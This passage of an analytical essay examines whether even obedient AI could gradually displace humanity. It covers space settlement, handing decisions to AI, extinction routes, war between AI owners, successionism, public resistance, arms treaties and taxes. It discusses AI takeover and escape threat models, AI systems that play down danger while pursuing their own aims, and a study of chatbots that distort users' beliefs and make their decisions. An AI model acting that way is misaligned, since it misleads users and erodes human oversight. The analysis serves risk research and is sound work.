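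In 2012, Shulman gave further reasons to think the locusts' advantage would be small. Because the universe is expanding, ships can reach only galaxies within a few billion light years, so a tiny difference in speed can't compound forever. Digital instructions can include error-correcting codes, which would keep a probe's values from drifting the way living things' traits do. Once few unclaimed systems remain, a civilisation that wants to use its resources has no reason to burn the last of them. In response, Hanson agreed that patient settlers could keep a large share if they started with a large share of the frontier, but thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control.

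Holding territory may matter more than reaching it quickly. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defence beats attack in space at perhaps 80 per cent. Distances are so great that the first to arrive could probably hold a system with a small fraction of its resources, unless an attacker sent far more. The commenter concluded that letting locusts compete freely would reduce the future's expected value by only about 20 per cent.

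That figure is based on people losing everything if attack wins and nothing if defence wins. But strong defences would also protect whatever the locusts had reached first. If they got to a tenth of the galaxies before anyone else, the expected loss would rise to 28 per cent. The commenter also mentioned vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state, which might let a group with few resources destroy everything. Another worry was that a rush to launch probes would favour whoever spent the least time thinking. Carlsmith says people often tell him they are confident that defence wins in space, and their confidence surprises him.

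If every AI serves its owner, some owners would also have to want growth for its own sake before there could be any locusts. Hardly anyone wants to burn galaxies, but Carlsmith thinks owners could drift into wanting growth for itself, because a competitor that does may gain a slight edge whenever growth conflicts with other goals. Companies that promote managers for growth already reward something similar, although their shareholders can still ask them to pay out the money.

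## Would displacement be a catastrophe, or end in extinction?

If machines did nearly all the work and made nearly all the decisions, people might still be better off than they are now. *Gradual Disempowerment* treats handing decisions to AI mostly as a loss. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that if the AI is aligned, handing them over could be very good, and refusing to could be a grave mistake.

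### Could handing over control be wise?

The essay's reason is that people are selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. Families don't let a ten-year-old make their biggest decisions, and every politician may seem like a ten-year-old compared with a superhuman AI. Handing over a decision can also give people more control over the result. A patient is more likely to get the result he wants if he lets a surgeon operate than if he operates on himself.

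The surgeon analogy works only if the AI serves the people it governs. An AI that does what its owner wants might serve a president very well while governing badly for everyone else. The essay suggests giving everybody an AI that represents their political interests, which would help as long as the president still had to listen to the public.

The essay also guesses that all people losing power even though technical alignment works is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. A few dozen people control the leading states and AI companies. The author finds it hard to see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI laboratories would end up powerless if they had truthful AI to warn them.

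The figure is a rough guess by someone who had spent a couple of days on the subject. It is also little comfort to most people, because a world in which only a small elite keeps power falls under "concentration of power" in that estimate.

Others think that permanently losing influence would be a catastrophe even under a kind and competent ruler. One reason is that people change their minds about what is right. If the British government of 1750 had handed power to an AI that carried out its wishes perfectly and forever, the slave trade might still be legal. Parliament banned it in 1807, after campaigners had changed enough minds. A wise AI might have reached the same conclusion, but nobody could have made it do so.

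People may also value governing themselves, no matter how well someone else could govern them. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) complains that even optimistic visions of the future leave little room for self-determination. She describes talking to an employee of a large AI company who expected AI to rule humanity permanently. He didn't want this, but he saw no alternative and thought it much better than everyone dying.

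In November 2026 AI leaders argued about this in public. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand authority to superintelligent systems, and think that in many cases it should. Supporters cite self-driving cars, arguing that human driving is hard to defend once the cars are clearly safer. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society, and Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

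Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering free will, as Castro (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by Mills's report, which it had published.

Amodei's distinction makes sense for any single task, but people could lose control just by delegating one task after another. A ministry might let AI draft its budget, then choose its suppliers, then answer its critics, until the minister only signed the results. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science. People could then have little understanding of the decisions they were making, even if they kept all their formal rights to make them.

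On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* cited human control as a reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. If that is right, people could lose control even of a system that was willing to obey them but far beyond their understanding.

### Could people take control back?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an analysis from October 2026, distinguishes extinction from an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and from permanent disempowerment. Each needs its own evidence. People who have handed decisions to AI may still be able to replace the system or change its instructions, so anyone who calls their disempowerment permanent has to explain why those people could never do either.

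The analysis also shows how to add up the risks. Let p be the probability of a disaster on the scale of a whole civilisation, Q the chance that humanity would then avoid all of these outcomes, and s the probability of reaching one of them without such a disaster. The total risk is

p(1 − Q) + s.

Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of a disaster and humanity has a 90 per cent chance of surviving it. Disasters then add 2 percentage points to the total. Gradual displacement belongs mostly in s, so an estimate of disasters alone leaves it out.

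*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* expects the slow pace of the process to help. A coup or an AI takeover might be too advanced to stop by the time anyone noticed, but people could watch gradual disempowerment develop, understand it much better than anyone can today, and use powerful AI to respond. The paper concludes that most work on the problem can wait.

That is a good argument if people notice while they can still act. In Critch's production web they notice too late, because goods stay cheap until the firms are impossible to shut down. A practical test would be whether a country could switch off its AI for a month and still supply food, electricity and medicine. Countries might fail this test long before anyone felt oppressed. To pass, a country would need spare equipment and people who can run a power station without AI, but a government trying to save money would probably cut both.

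### What would it take to kill everyone?

Permanent loss of control would not by itself cause human extinction. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 scholarly review, explains why wiping out humanity would be difficult. A catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across the wide range of environments people inhabit, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or have children. People would also have to fail to find a defence in time.

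In 2025 three researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, tried to work out how AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, disease or climate change. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, described the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. Firing all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads would most likely leave survivors, because people are too spread out to target and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the farmland. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually repopulate the planet.

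A combination of engineered diseases could probably kill nearly everyone, but extinction would also require something to reach the communities that isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming would not cause extinction, since people could move towards the poles. The one way the team found to make the whole planet uninhabitable was to release a few hundred million tonnes of greenhouse gases much more powerful than carbon dioxide. That is less than the world's annual plastic production, and the gases last for hundreds or thousands of years.

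Vermeer wrote that none of this could happen by accident. An AI would need to aim for extinction, control the necessary weapons or factories, persuade people to help it, hide what it was doing, and keep going after society collapsed. Displacement could meet nearly all of these conditions without anybody intending harm. A self-sufficient machine economy would already control the factories, would hardly need human helpers, and could run without people. Obedient machines would lack only the aim, so either an owner would have to want extinction or the economy would have to cause it as a side effect that the RAND team did not expect.

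*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, objects that an AI in full control could take as long as it needed to hunt down survivors, and that past genocides show that killing a population doesn't require advanced technology. This is a fair answer to the point about isolated communities, but it also assumes an AI that wants people dead.

### Pollution and depletion

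A large enough side effect is physically possible if an automated economy grows as fast as Binder expects. People use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, nearly all of which ends up as heat, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If energy use doubled every year along with output, and the energy came from nuclear power, then after seven years there would be enough waste heat to warm the planet more than a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air would. After ten years there would be enough for at least 10°C of warming, and after thirteen for more than 60°C, though the oceans would delay some of the warming.

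Solar power would add much less heat, because the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway. But after eight doublings, panels as efficient as today's would have to cover practically all the land on Earth, including farmland.

The gases in RAND's scenario could also build up through neglect. Industry now leaks very roughly 30,000 tonnes a year of the longest-lived ones, such as sulphur hexafluoride, which is used in electrical equipment. After ten doublings, the economy would be about a thousand times larger. If it still leaked the same amount per unit of output, it would release a few hundred million tonnes in about ten years. Vermeer judges that this couldn't happen by accident, which is reasonable for today's economy but much less so for one that large.

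Somebody would have to let the growth continue while people fell ill. They might, because each request to an AI could look harmless on its own. An owner who asks her AI for one more power station gets all the profit, while everyone on Earth shares the heat. Her AI would tell her this if she asked, but it would still build the station because she wants it. Carbon dioxide has built up in much the same way.

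The difference is that the owners would themselves become victims, within years rather than generations. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* calls for concrete examples of this kind, such as heavy emissions or an end to food production, and expresses doubt that competition would be strong enough to make well-informed leaders accept them. Only a few states and companies would have to agree on a limit, and their AI systems could help them.

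However, the essay also suggests that, as a last resort, those leaders could wait out the ferocious competition in a bunker or as brain scans, and later take charge of whatever their AI had won. A leader who believed in such a refuge would have less reason to stop the competition, and the refuge could not hold all eight billion people.

### Losing food and the protection of the law

People can also starve while food is plentiful. During the Irish famine of the 1840s, about a million people died while Ireland went on exporting grain and cattle, because the potato crop had failed and the poor could not afford other food. The courts and the police kept protecting property. People priced out of land and energy by automated businesses could end up in the same position without anyone ordering their deaths, while aligned AIs collected rent and guarded warehouses for their owners.

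A government might go further and take land from people who still owned some. A state at war could want their fields for factories or solar panels, and an AI aligned with the state would help draft the law and carry out the evictions. The owners' AI could object in court, but that would help only as long as the state obeyed its courts.

But this would kill everyone only if indifference were almost universal. If feeding humanity costs about 1 per cent of today's output, then after the economy had doubled ten times, someone who owned a hundred-thousandth of it could pay for everyone's food. One generous billionaire or small country would be enough, provided some farmland was left and nobody stopped the deliveries. People who grow their own food would survive without help unless somebody drove them off their land too. Neglect could therefore kill a great many people, but it would not cause extinction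 unless pollution or war killed the survivors.

### War between obedient machines

Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, describes the most direct route from obedient AI to disaster in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024). He expects the first AI systems with human-level abilities to follow their owners' orders, because people in charge of AI projects like power and prefer their own values to everyone else's. In his scenario, more and more people get such systems, which can improve themselves. Eventually one owner tells an AI to hide, build factories underground or far from Earth, make itself more intelligent, and take over.

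In Herd's view, whoever attacked first would probably win, so nobody could safely wait. Decent people would hesitate to risk mass destruction, which would give the most vicious an advantage. The AI would obey an order to attack because it is aligned with the person who gives it.

Whether this is right depends largely on whether a surprise attack could permanently end the rivalry between leaders. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes that rivalry as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each side can punish the other for cheating, so cooperation can last. Herd thinks the game would be played only once, because a successful attacker would leave nobody able to retaliate.

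The number of owners also matters. Herd notes that nuclear deterrence has survived so far with only nine countries taking part. Suppose that each owner has a one in a thousand chance of ordering an attack in any given year, and that these chances are independent. Nine owners then have a 64 per cent chance of getting through 50 years without an attack, while a hundred owners have less than a 1 per cent chance.

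Herd suggests that a small group of owners with similar values could act together to stop others from building such AI. They might also watch for secret projects, perhaps using encryption to protect everyone else's privacy, though he doesn't know whether that is possible. In a later edit, he concluded that humanity could survive with a handful of these systems under government control, but not indefinitely. He hoped the first governments to have them would see the danger, declare a moratorium and share the benefits.

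One reader found a contradiction in the argument. Herd says that it would be hard for the first owner of powerful AI to prevent anyone else from building it, but also that the first attacker would probably win. An attack that can defeat every rival can also stop new ones from appearing. Herd agreed that the same abilities would make both possible, but answered that such an act might be bloody, so responsible people would put it off until somebody worse did it first.

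That answer saves the argument, but it makes dictatorship a more likely result than extinction, because an attacker who wants to rule needs people to rule, or at least wants to stay alive. Extinction would require weapons that killed more people than the attacker intended, an attacker who didn't mind dying, or several owners who retaliated with engineered diseases. Conventional and nuclear weapons would probably leave survivors, if the RAND team is right. Herd himself lists permanent dystopia as a possible outcome alongside extinction.

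### People who would accept extinction

In the routes described so far, nearly everyone dies against their will. Critch thinks a minority would let it happen. He uses "successionism" to mean accepting machines as a successor species, knowing that this will lead to human extinction within our lifetimes. Some of his colleagues have told him that humanity probably doesn't deserve to survive. Others would sacrifice humanity for a future of enhanced or digital beings.

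This fills a gap in the argument by explaining why an aligned AI would take part. An AI that obeys a successionist will help replace humanity if its owner asks, or will run the owner's factories without regard for anyone's air and water. Critch expects 1 to 10 per cent of people to tolerate the process, and to gain power from it until they die too.

His evidence is weak. From conversations with hundreds of people in AI, he estimates that more than 1 per cent of AI developers, and maybe as many as 10 per cent, feel this way. Those conversations weren't a survey, and AI developers are an unusual group to generalize from. People may also defend a shocking idea in conversation that they would never act on, especially if acting on it would kill their children.

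It is also unclear why successionists would become powerful. A group that spent nothing on keeping people alive could reinvest more, but the advantage would level off. Suppose successionists began with 5 per cent of world output, and their output eventually grew by a factor of 2.5 relative to everyone else's. They would still end up with only about 12 per cent, and even that much relative growth would require their rivals to spend very generously on their people. A reader of Critch's forecast similarly argued that people who strongly oppose extinction hold most of the world's wealth and political power. He thought the harder problem would be getting them to agree that extinction was coming and on what to do about it.

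Resignation is probably much more common than successionism. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, says the AI industry has a "silent consensus" that machines will take over running companies and governments. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he told an audience in October that people expect this takeover because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good. His account doesn't support Critch's figure. The employee Teslo met accepted rule by AI partly because he thought it would keep people alive.

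*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes how people might come to accept displacement without anyone wanting extinction. Its author set out to make the best case for the opposing side and found it more convincing than expected. In the scenario, about 20 companies in several rival blocs develop advanced AI, and hundreds more adapt it for customers. Whoever deploys slightly misaligned AI gains an advantage, and people adopt beliefs that justify what they are doing. They say that an AI is entitled to its own projects, or that they don't care what happens in 20 years. Most choose AI that plays down the danger, and they dismiss warnings from those who still use truthful systems.

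This is more believable than a conspiracy of successionists, because people often adjust their beliefs to suit their interests. But the machines in the story have their own aims, so they are imperfectly aligned. If AI were fully aligned, the people who had talked themselves into it would still own everything and could stop when the consequences became obvious.

### Critch's forecast

In October 2024 Critch published his personal estimate that humanity had a 15 per cent chance of surviving the development of AI. He saw a 35 per cent chance of extinction from losing control of one of the first AI systems with human-level abilities. He saw a further 50 per cent chance of extinction from "industrial dehumanization", in which people gradually automate all the industries that a machine economy needs, and then die from pollution, depleted resources, war or some combination of these.

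| Cause of extinction | Probability | When it would probably become unavoidable | When the last people would die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early loss of control | 35% | By 2030 | Before 2040 |
| Industrial dehumanization | 50% | 2030 to 2040 | 2040 to 2050 |

By these figures, even if humanity avoided an early loss of control, it would have about a 77 per cent chance of dying out from industrial dehumanization. Critch asked readers to treat the forecast as something they could help to change. The forecast has no published model, and the larger part of it depends on his estimate of how many people would tolerate the process. It does show how seriously Critch, one of the argument's main authors, takes the argument. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* differs sharply from him and considers misalignment and concentration of power much more likely to cause disaster.

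A reader objected that if technology could replace all human industry, somebody would use it, deliberately or by accident, to kill everyone before slow extinction could happen. Critch agreed that the risk of extinction within the following ten years came mostly from an early loss of control. But he had included deaths as late as 2050, which leaves time for a slower process.

That deals with the dates but not the technology. A world that could run every mine and laboratory without people in 2040 could also produce the engineered diseases that the RAND team thought might kill nearly everyone. It would have that ability throughout the slow process, so the longer people survived the pollution, the more chances somebody would have to kill them by quicker means.

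## Could people agree to stop it?

Hardly anyone wants the outcomes described so far, and a gradual process would leave people time to object. Premise 4 is that competitors nevertheless fail to agree on limits. Governments usually need support at home to make agreements abroad, so agreement depends partly on whether people would resist displacement.

### Would people put up with it?

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks many people would resist. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, he criticises gradual scenarios for treating people as onlookers, since disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organised resistance. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812. Farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s, and Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Jedlička points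 out that AI threatens many highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than earlier workers were.

Jedlička also expects people to react before the technology arrives. A rumour that a bank is about to fail can cause the rush of withdrawals that ruins it. A forecast that machines will displace everyone could instead prove false, if enough people believe it and act to prevent the displacement. He uses "social singularity" for the point at which such reactions become strong enough to redirect AI development.

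His examples also suggest that resistance works best when the machine's advantage is small or the employer still needs the workers. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the textile industry kept mechanising. The Swing rioters were more successful. Many farmers were slow to bring threshing machines back, probably because labour was so cheap that the machines saved them little. The screenwriters stopped work for nearly five months, and the studios gave way because they needed scripts. As AI improved, its advantage would grow and employers would need workers less, so people would have to resist early.

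Jedlička imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and investments depend on AI, and people who have lost their work to it. A failed revolt could strengthen those in power and delay change for decades. He also expects countries to respond differently, with the European Union perhaps protecting workers better than the United States. But the countries that protected workers might lose influence if their economies grew more slowly. Conflict makes a smooth decline into powerlessness less likely, but a violent or uneven decline could still leave people powerless.

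### Data centres on the ballot

Opponents of AI's expansion are already winning votes in the United States. In the November 2026 elections, there were 41 local measures in ten states to restrict the building of data centres, according to a CNBC count cited in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026). *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda* (Miller, 2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. In Joliet, Illinois, nearly 80 per cent of voters said no to data centres for AI. Miller also cites a national poll in which more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote. Ohio was the centre of the movement, according to *How Data Center Opponents Won the Election* (Gearino, 2026).

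The voters' reasons had little to do with losing power to machines. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs, local control and the speed of construction. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds pollution. A developer that built its own power station and kept the air clean might win the next vote. It could also move to another county or another country. Joliet's vote was only advisory, and 41 local measures cover a tiny part of the United States.

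But these voters have some influence that doesn't depend on anyone's labour. A town can refuse a building permit whether or not its residents have jobs. AI companies need land and electricity, so voters who controlled planning law could still slow them down after machines had taken over most work. That influence would last only as long as courts and police enforced planning decisions.

### How one safeguard can weaken another

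Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments, markets and culture may not keep one another in check, because their influence on one another can also do harm. The tobacco industry spent decades using its profits to sway governments and public attitudes. AI companies could use theirs to weaken laws that protect human workers, and could spend more on this as their profits grew.

A remedy can also move a problem somewhere else, which Kulveit and colleagues call shifting the burden. Suppose a family that used to pay $15,000 a year in tax loses its wages and starts receiving $30,000 a year from a tax on AI profits. The family can still pay its rent, but the government no longer needs its money and could ruin the family by stopping the payments. A government that protects people from manipulative AI content has to decide what counts as manipulative, which gives it power over what they read. Giving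 voters more direct control of the government would reduce both dangers, but would leave policy more exposed to whoever shaped public opinion.

These are good reasons to expect side effects, but they don't show that every remedy fails. Tobacco companies delayed regulation for a long time, yet the share of American adults who smoke has fallen from about 42 per cent in 1965 to about 11 per cent. Doctors, courts, taxes and changing social norms eventually reduced smoking despite the industry's wealth, but this took half a century, and displacement might take much less time.

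### Would people notice what they had given up?

Resistance also depends on people using their own judgement, and some already hand it to AI. *Who's in Charge?* was the first large study of this. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*. The team used AI to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025.

The ratings identified conversations that might lead users to believe something false, adopt the chatbot's moral judgements in place of their own, or let it make decisions that should reflect their own values, such as how to end a relationship. In a test, more than 95 per cent of the AI's ratings were within one level of a person's on a four-level scale.

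Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the chatbot might badly distort a user's beliefs, made up 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. A service with 100 million conversations a day would still have 76,000 such cases daily. Milder cases were much more common in some areas. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to disempower the user, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software. In 0.048 per cent of all conversations, users showed signs of having actually adopted a distorted belief. This figure is probably too low, because few people return to a chatbot to report that it misled them.

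Users mostly sought this out. They repeatedly asked who was right or what they should say, and seldom argued with the answer. In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with at least moderate potential to disempower the user were rated more favorably than average. Such conversations also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though this may only be because different users gave feedback.

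For the displacement argument, the approval ratings matter more than the low percentages. Companies compete for users, so they have a reason to offer AI that flatters people and decides for them. This counts against Jedlička's suggestion that people will resent AI that limits their freedom, although he expects others to grow attached to it. But the worst results come from private life. Asking AI for advice about a partner is very different from giving up a vote, and someone who does it could easily still vote against a data centre.

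### What arms treaties suggest

Even a country whose citizens all wanted limits would have to worry about rivals that didn't adopt them. Arms control treaties are the closest precedents, and their record is mixed.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let five countries keep their weapons while the other members promised not to build any. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency track nuclear material and aim to notice within about a month if eight kilograms of separated plutonium go missing, because a country might need only weeks to turn it into a bomb. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while a member, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. But only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, whereas President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s.

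The treaty could survive these failures partly because its strongest members had kept their own weapons. A similar agreement on AI would let a few countries automate fully while the rest held back. That might prevent a war, but most of humanity would depend on those few countries.

Chemical and biological weapons show how much inspection matters. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has inspectors, and by 2023 its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspectors, and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. Inspection doesn't always work. Syria joined the chemical convention in 2013, but its air force dropped sarin on a rebel-held town in 2017. Large armies also found gas fairly easy to give up, because masks and protective suits make it much less useful against a prepared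 enemy.

Landmines are a more worrying precedent. More than 160 countries joined the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out. In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave because they felt threatened by Russia, which was using mines heavily in Ukraine. Automation would be far more useful than mines, so countries would be under even more pressure to abandon a treaty against it.

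A treaty can reduce that pressure by making it expensive to stay outside. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricts trade in them with countries that don't join. Scientists can also detect violations by measuring the gases in the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, were rising again. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell.

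Industry had affordable substitutes for most of these chemicals, but it would have none for AI. Countries could still limit long-lived greenhouse gases, or the energy that an economy uses, in a similar way, because nobody could hide dangerous amounts of either for long. Such an agreement could prevent some of the ways humanity might go extinct, even if it saved no jobs.

### Rules for autonomous weapons

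In November 2026, UN talks on autonomous weapons ended with a promise to develop rules within two years. The agreement leaves open whether those rules will be binding. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). As with landmines, the countries that objected are among those whose weapons matter most. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law called the outcome "disappointing but could have been much worse". ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the effort has stalled.

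A binding treaty would also be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone that needs a pilot may look the same as one that doesn't, and its owner could convert one into the other with a software update after the inspectors left. Inspectors could study records of who approved each strike, but these would help only if the army kept them honestly. Limits on the number or range of drones would be easier to check, though they would restrict piloted drones as well.

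Some limits need little verification, because each side wants them whatever the other does. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A leader gains little from a machine that might start a nuclear war by mistake, though fear of a first strike could make such a machine more attractive.

### Slowing the development of AI

People who build AI have also asked for help in slowing down. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him. If they all mean it, they are in much the same position as Critch's boards, who would prefer a slower race but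 won't slow down alone.

In November, Amodei proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require developers to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their laboratories, and it would allow the government to block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", a term for rules that serve an industry instead of restraining it.

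The wait would reduce the danger that owners gamble on one barely tested successor after another. How far it would set a company back depends on how quickly models follow each other. Suppose a company takes six months to build a model and then waits 75 days before starting the next. Each model then takes about eight and a half months, so a rival that doesn't wait builds nearly three in the time the company builds two. A law that covered every American company would remove this disadvantage between them but not against foreign rivals, which is why the letter's call for international work matters.

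Both proposals deal with how companies develop AI and leave employers, armies and ministries free to use it, so neither would stop AI that already obeys its owner from displacing people. Slowing development would mainly give people more time to negotiate limits on how AI is used.

### Would AI make bargains easier?

Carlsmith is optimistic that people can avoid many of the races that every side dislikes. He mentions a common hope that better technology will make coordination much easier, though he admits that this is hard to achieve. The political scientist James Fearon explained in 1995 why countries sometimes fight even though a settlement would leave both better off. They may misjudge each other's strength and have reasons to bluff about their own. They may also be unable to trust each other to keep a settlement, especially if one is getting stronger.

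AI could help with misjudgement and bluffing. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that represent people's interests faithfully and can keep up with competitors, as well as better tools for forecasting and bargaining. Two governments could also let an AI inspect a secret laboratory, answer a single agreed question, and then be erased, so that neither side learned anything else. But both governments would have to trust the inspector, and the country better at building AI might know how to fool it or train it to secretly favour that country.

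The comments on Critch's *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024) include the more hopeful suggestion that AI might help people agree that they were heading for extinction, and on which policies would prevent it. If displacement took many years after powerful AI arrived, they would have plenty of time to use that help. But people would have to choose AI that told them unwelcome truths, and the approval ratings in *Who's in Charge?* give some reason to doubt that they would.

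Countries can trust each other more easily when cheating is easy to detect. Suppose two countries agree to slow down, and each gains 10 units a year while both comply. A country that cheats gains 12 a year until the other finds out, after which both race and gain only 6. Over ten years, a country gets 100 units if both comply, 72 if it cheats and is caught after two years, and 108 if it is caught after eight.

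These figures assume that the honest country can catch up once it rejoins the race. If the cheating country's industry doubled every year while the other's stood still, it would be four times as large after two years, and the honest country might discover the cheating too late to catch up. Industrial growth on that scale would at least be hard to hide, because satellites can detect mines, factories and power stations, though they can't detect improvements in software.

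Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, cite proposals for an international register of advanced chips, and suggest research on hardware that could show how owners use the chips. These measures would work as long as powerful AI needed large numbers of special chips. But one commenter on Critch's essay expected that, even if every country stopped building large data centres, algorithms and hardware would keep improving until people could build dangerous AI on ordinary personal computers within ten years. Another commenter agreed that a ten-year pause would be difficult but thought that even a one-year pause would substantially improve humanity's chances.

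### Which remedies could survive a rival?

Kulveit and colleagues concede that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop gradual disempowerment. They offer partial remedies, but warn that limits on AI would be much less effective if only some countries adopted them, because the most powerful economies might then be the ones whose people had the least influence. They add that the more a rule costs companies, the more they gain by evading it.

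Laws that require human control suffer from both problems, since oversight can slow a competitor down a great deal. They would last longest where speed matters little, or where all the competitors answer to the same government. A country could require a human judge in every criminal trial without losing any exports. Requiring human traders would be much harder, because the trading could move abroad. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest restricting AI systems' right to own assets. That would probably do little harm to the economy, because people could own whatever the AI used.

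A tax on automation could make firms automate less. In the ten-firm example from Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's layoff model, a tax of 31.5 cents per dollar of wages replaced would charge each firm for the sales its rivals lose when it automates, so all ten would automate only as much as is best for them jointly. But foreign firms that didn't pay the tax could undercut them. A government could charge the tax on imports and refund it on exports, as governments do with value-added tax, if it could tell how much automation had gone into a foreign product.

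Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax, whose main purpose is to raise revenue. Tokens are the small pieces of text by which companies usually charge for AI. With a 10 per cent tax, a company would owe the government 10 cents for every dollar's worth of tokens it sold to a final customer. They expect governments to need the money, and cite a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that taxes on labour can raise, as a share of national income:

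(1 − α)/(1 + ε(1 − α)).

Here α is capital's share of income, and ε measures how strongly taxable work shrinks as taxes rise. If ε is 1, the maximum falls from 37.5 per cent to about 9 per cent as capital's share rises from 40 to 90 per cent.

A company couldn't escape the token tax by moving its data centres abroad, because it would owe the tax wherever its customers were. But it could understate its token counts, or a customer could avoid buying tokens by running a freely available model on its own computers. Irwin and colleagues want cloud companies to check the counts, with a standard charge if that fails, but accept that auditors would currently need access to the models' inner workings. They note that the United States threatened tariffs over European taxes on digital services, but argue that a coalition could hold out, as the European Union did with its data protection and AI laws.

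A country could fairly easily keep the token tax even if a rival didn't have one, because the tax exempts sales between businesses and so wouldn't make the country's factories less competitive. But that exemption would also cover most sales within a production web, so the tax would hardly affect it. The tax could help support people, but it wouldn't keep them involved in production, and its revenue would grow more slowly than the economy as more of the output went to other machines.

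Shared ownership of capital needn't slow a competitor. If citizens own shares in automated companies, directly or through a national fund, the companies can grow as fast as any rival. The fund can also invest abroad and profit from the rival's growth. But foreign governments can freeze the fund's assets in their countries, as Western countries did with roughly $300 billion of Russia's reserves in 2022.

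The government that runs the fund could also cut its payments. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half during a budget crisis, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that he had the power to do so. Alaskans could at least vote against him. Shares that people hold in their own names are harder to take away, though poor people might sell them.

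Measuring human influence costs so little that competition wouldn't force anyone to stop doing it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest recording AI's share of national income separately from those of labour and capital. They would also track how many major corporate decisions AI makes, how much money it spends unsupervised and how complex laws have become. Governments can't enforce a limit on something they don't measure, though measurement alone wouldn't restrain anyone. *Who's in Charge?* shows that such research is possible but may depend on a company's willingness to open its records.

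Critch proposes strengthening industries that serve people and would gain little from serving machines, such as health care, farming, education and entertainment. If these industries grow rich and influential enough, they can lobby to protect the people they depend on. A hospital chain, for example, has a commercial reason to oppose policies that would kill its patients. Critch calls this regulatory capture, with humanity as the special interest group. He has followed his own advice by working on a company that uses AI to collect patients' medical records, research their questions and prepare them for appointments.

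One reader asked how people could keep this influence without the economic, political or military power to enforce it. Critch replied that they couldn't, and that people have to keep some power over machines. He wants to preserve the influence they still have as the final customers of health care.

The plan could therefore help people hold on to power but not win it back. It also needs customers who can pay, so it depends on wages, dividends or public spending. Another reader of Critch's essay thought machines would multiply so fast that any industry specific to people would soon be a tiny part of the economy. Preventing that would slow a country's growth. If these industries kept a constant fifth of its output, a rival that reinvested everything would double its lead each time its own output doubled five times, or every five years if its output doubled annually. If they grew more slowly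 than the rest of the economy, the burden would shrink, but so, probably, would their influence.

### The danger of suppressing competition

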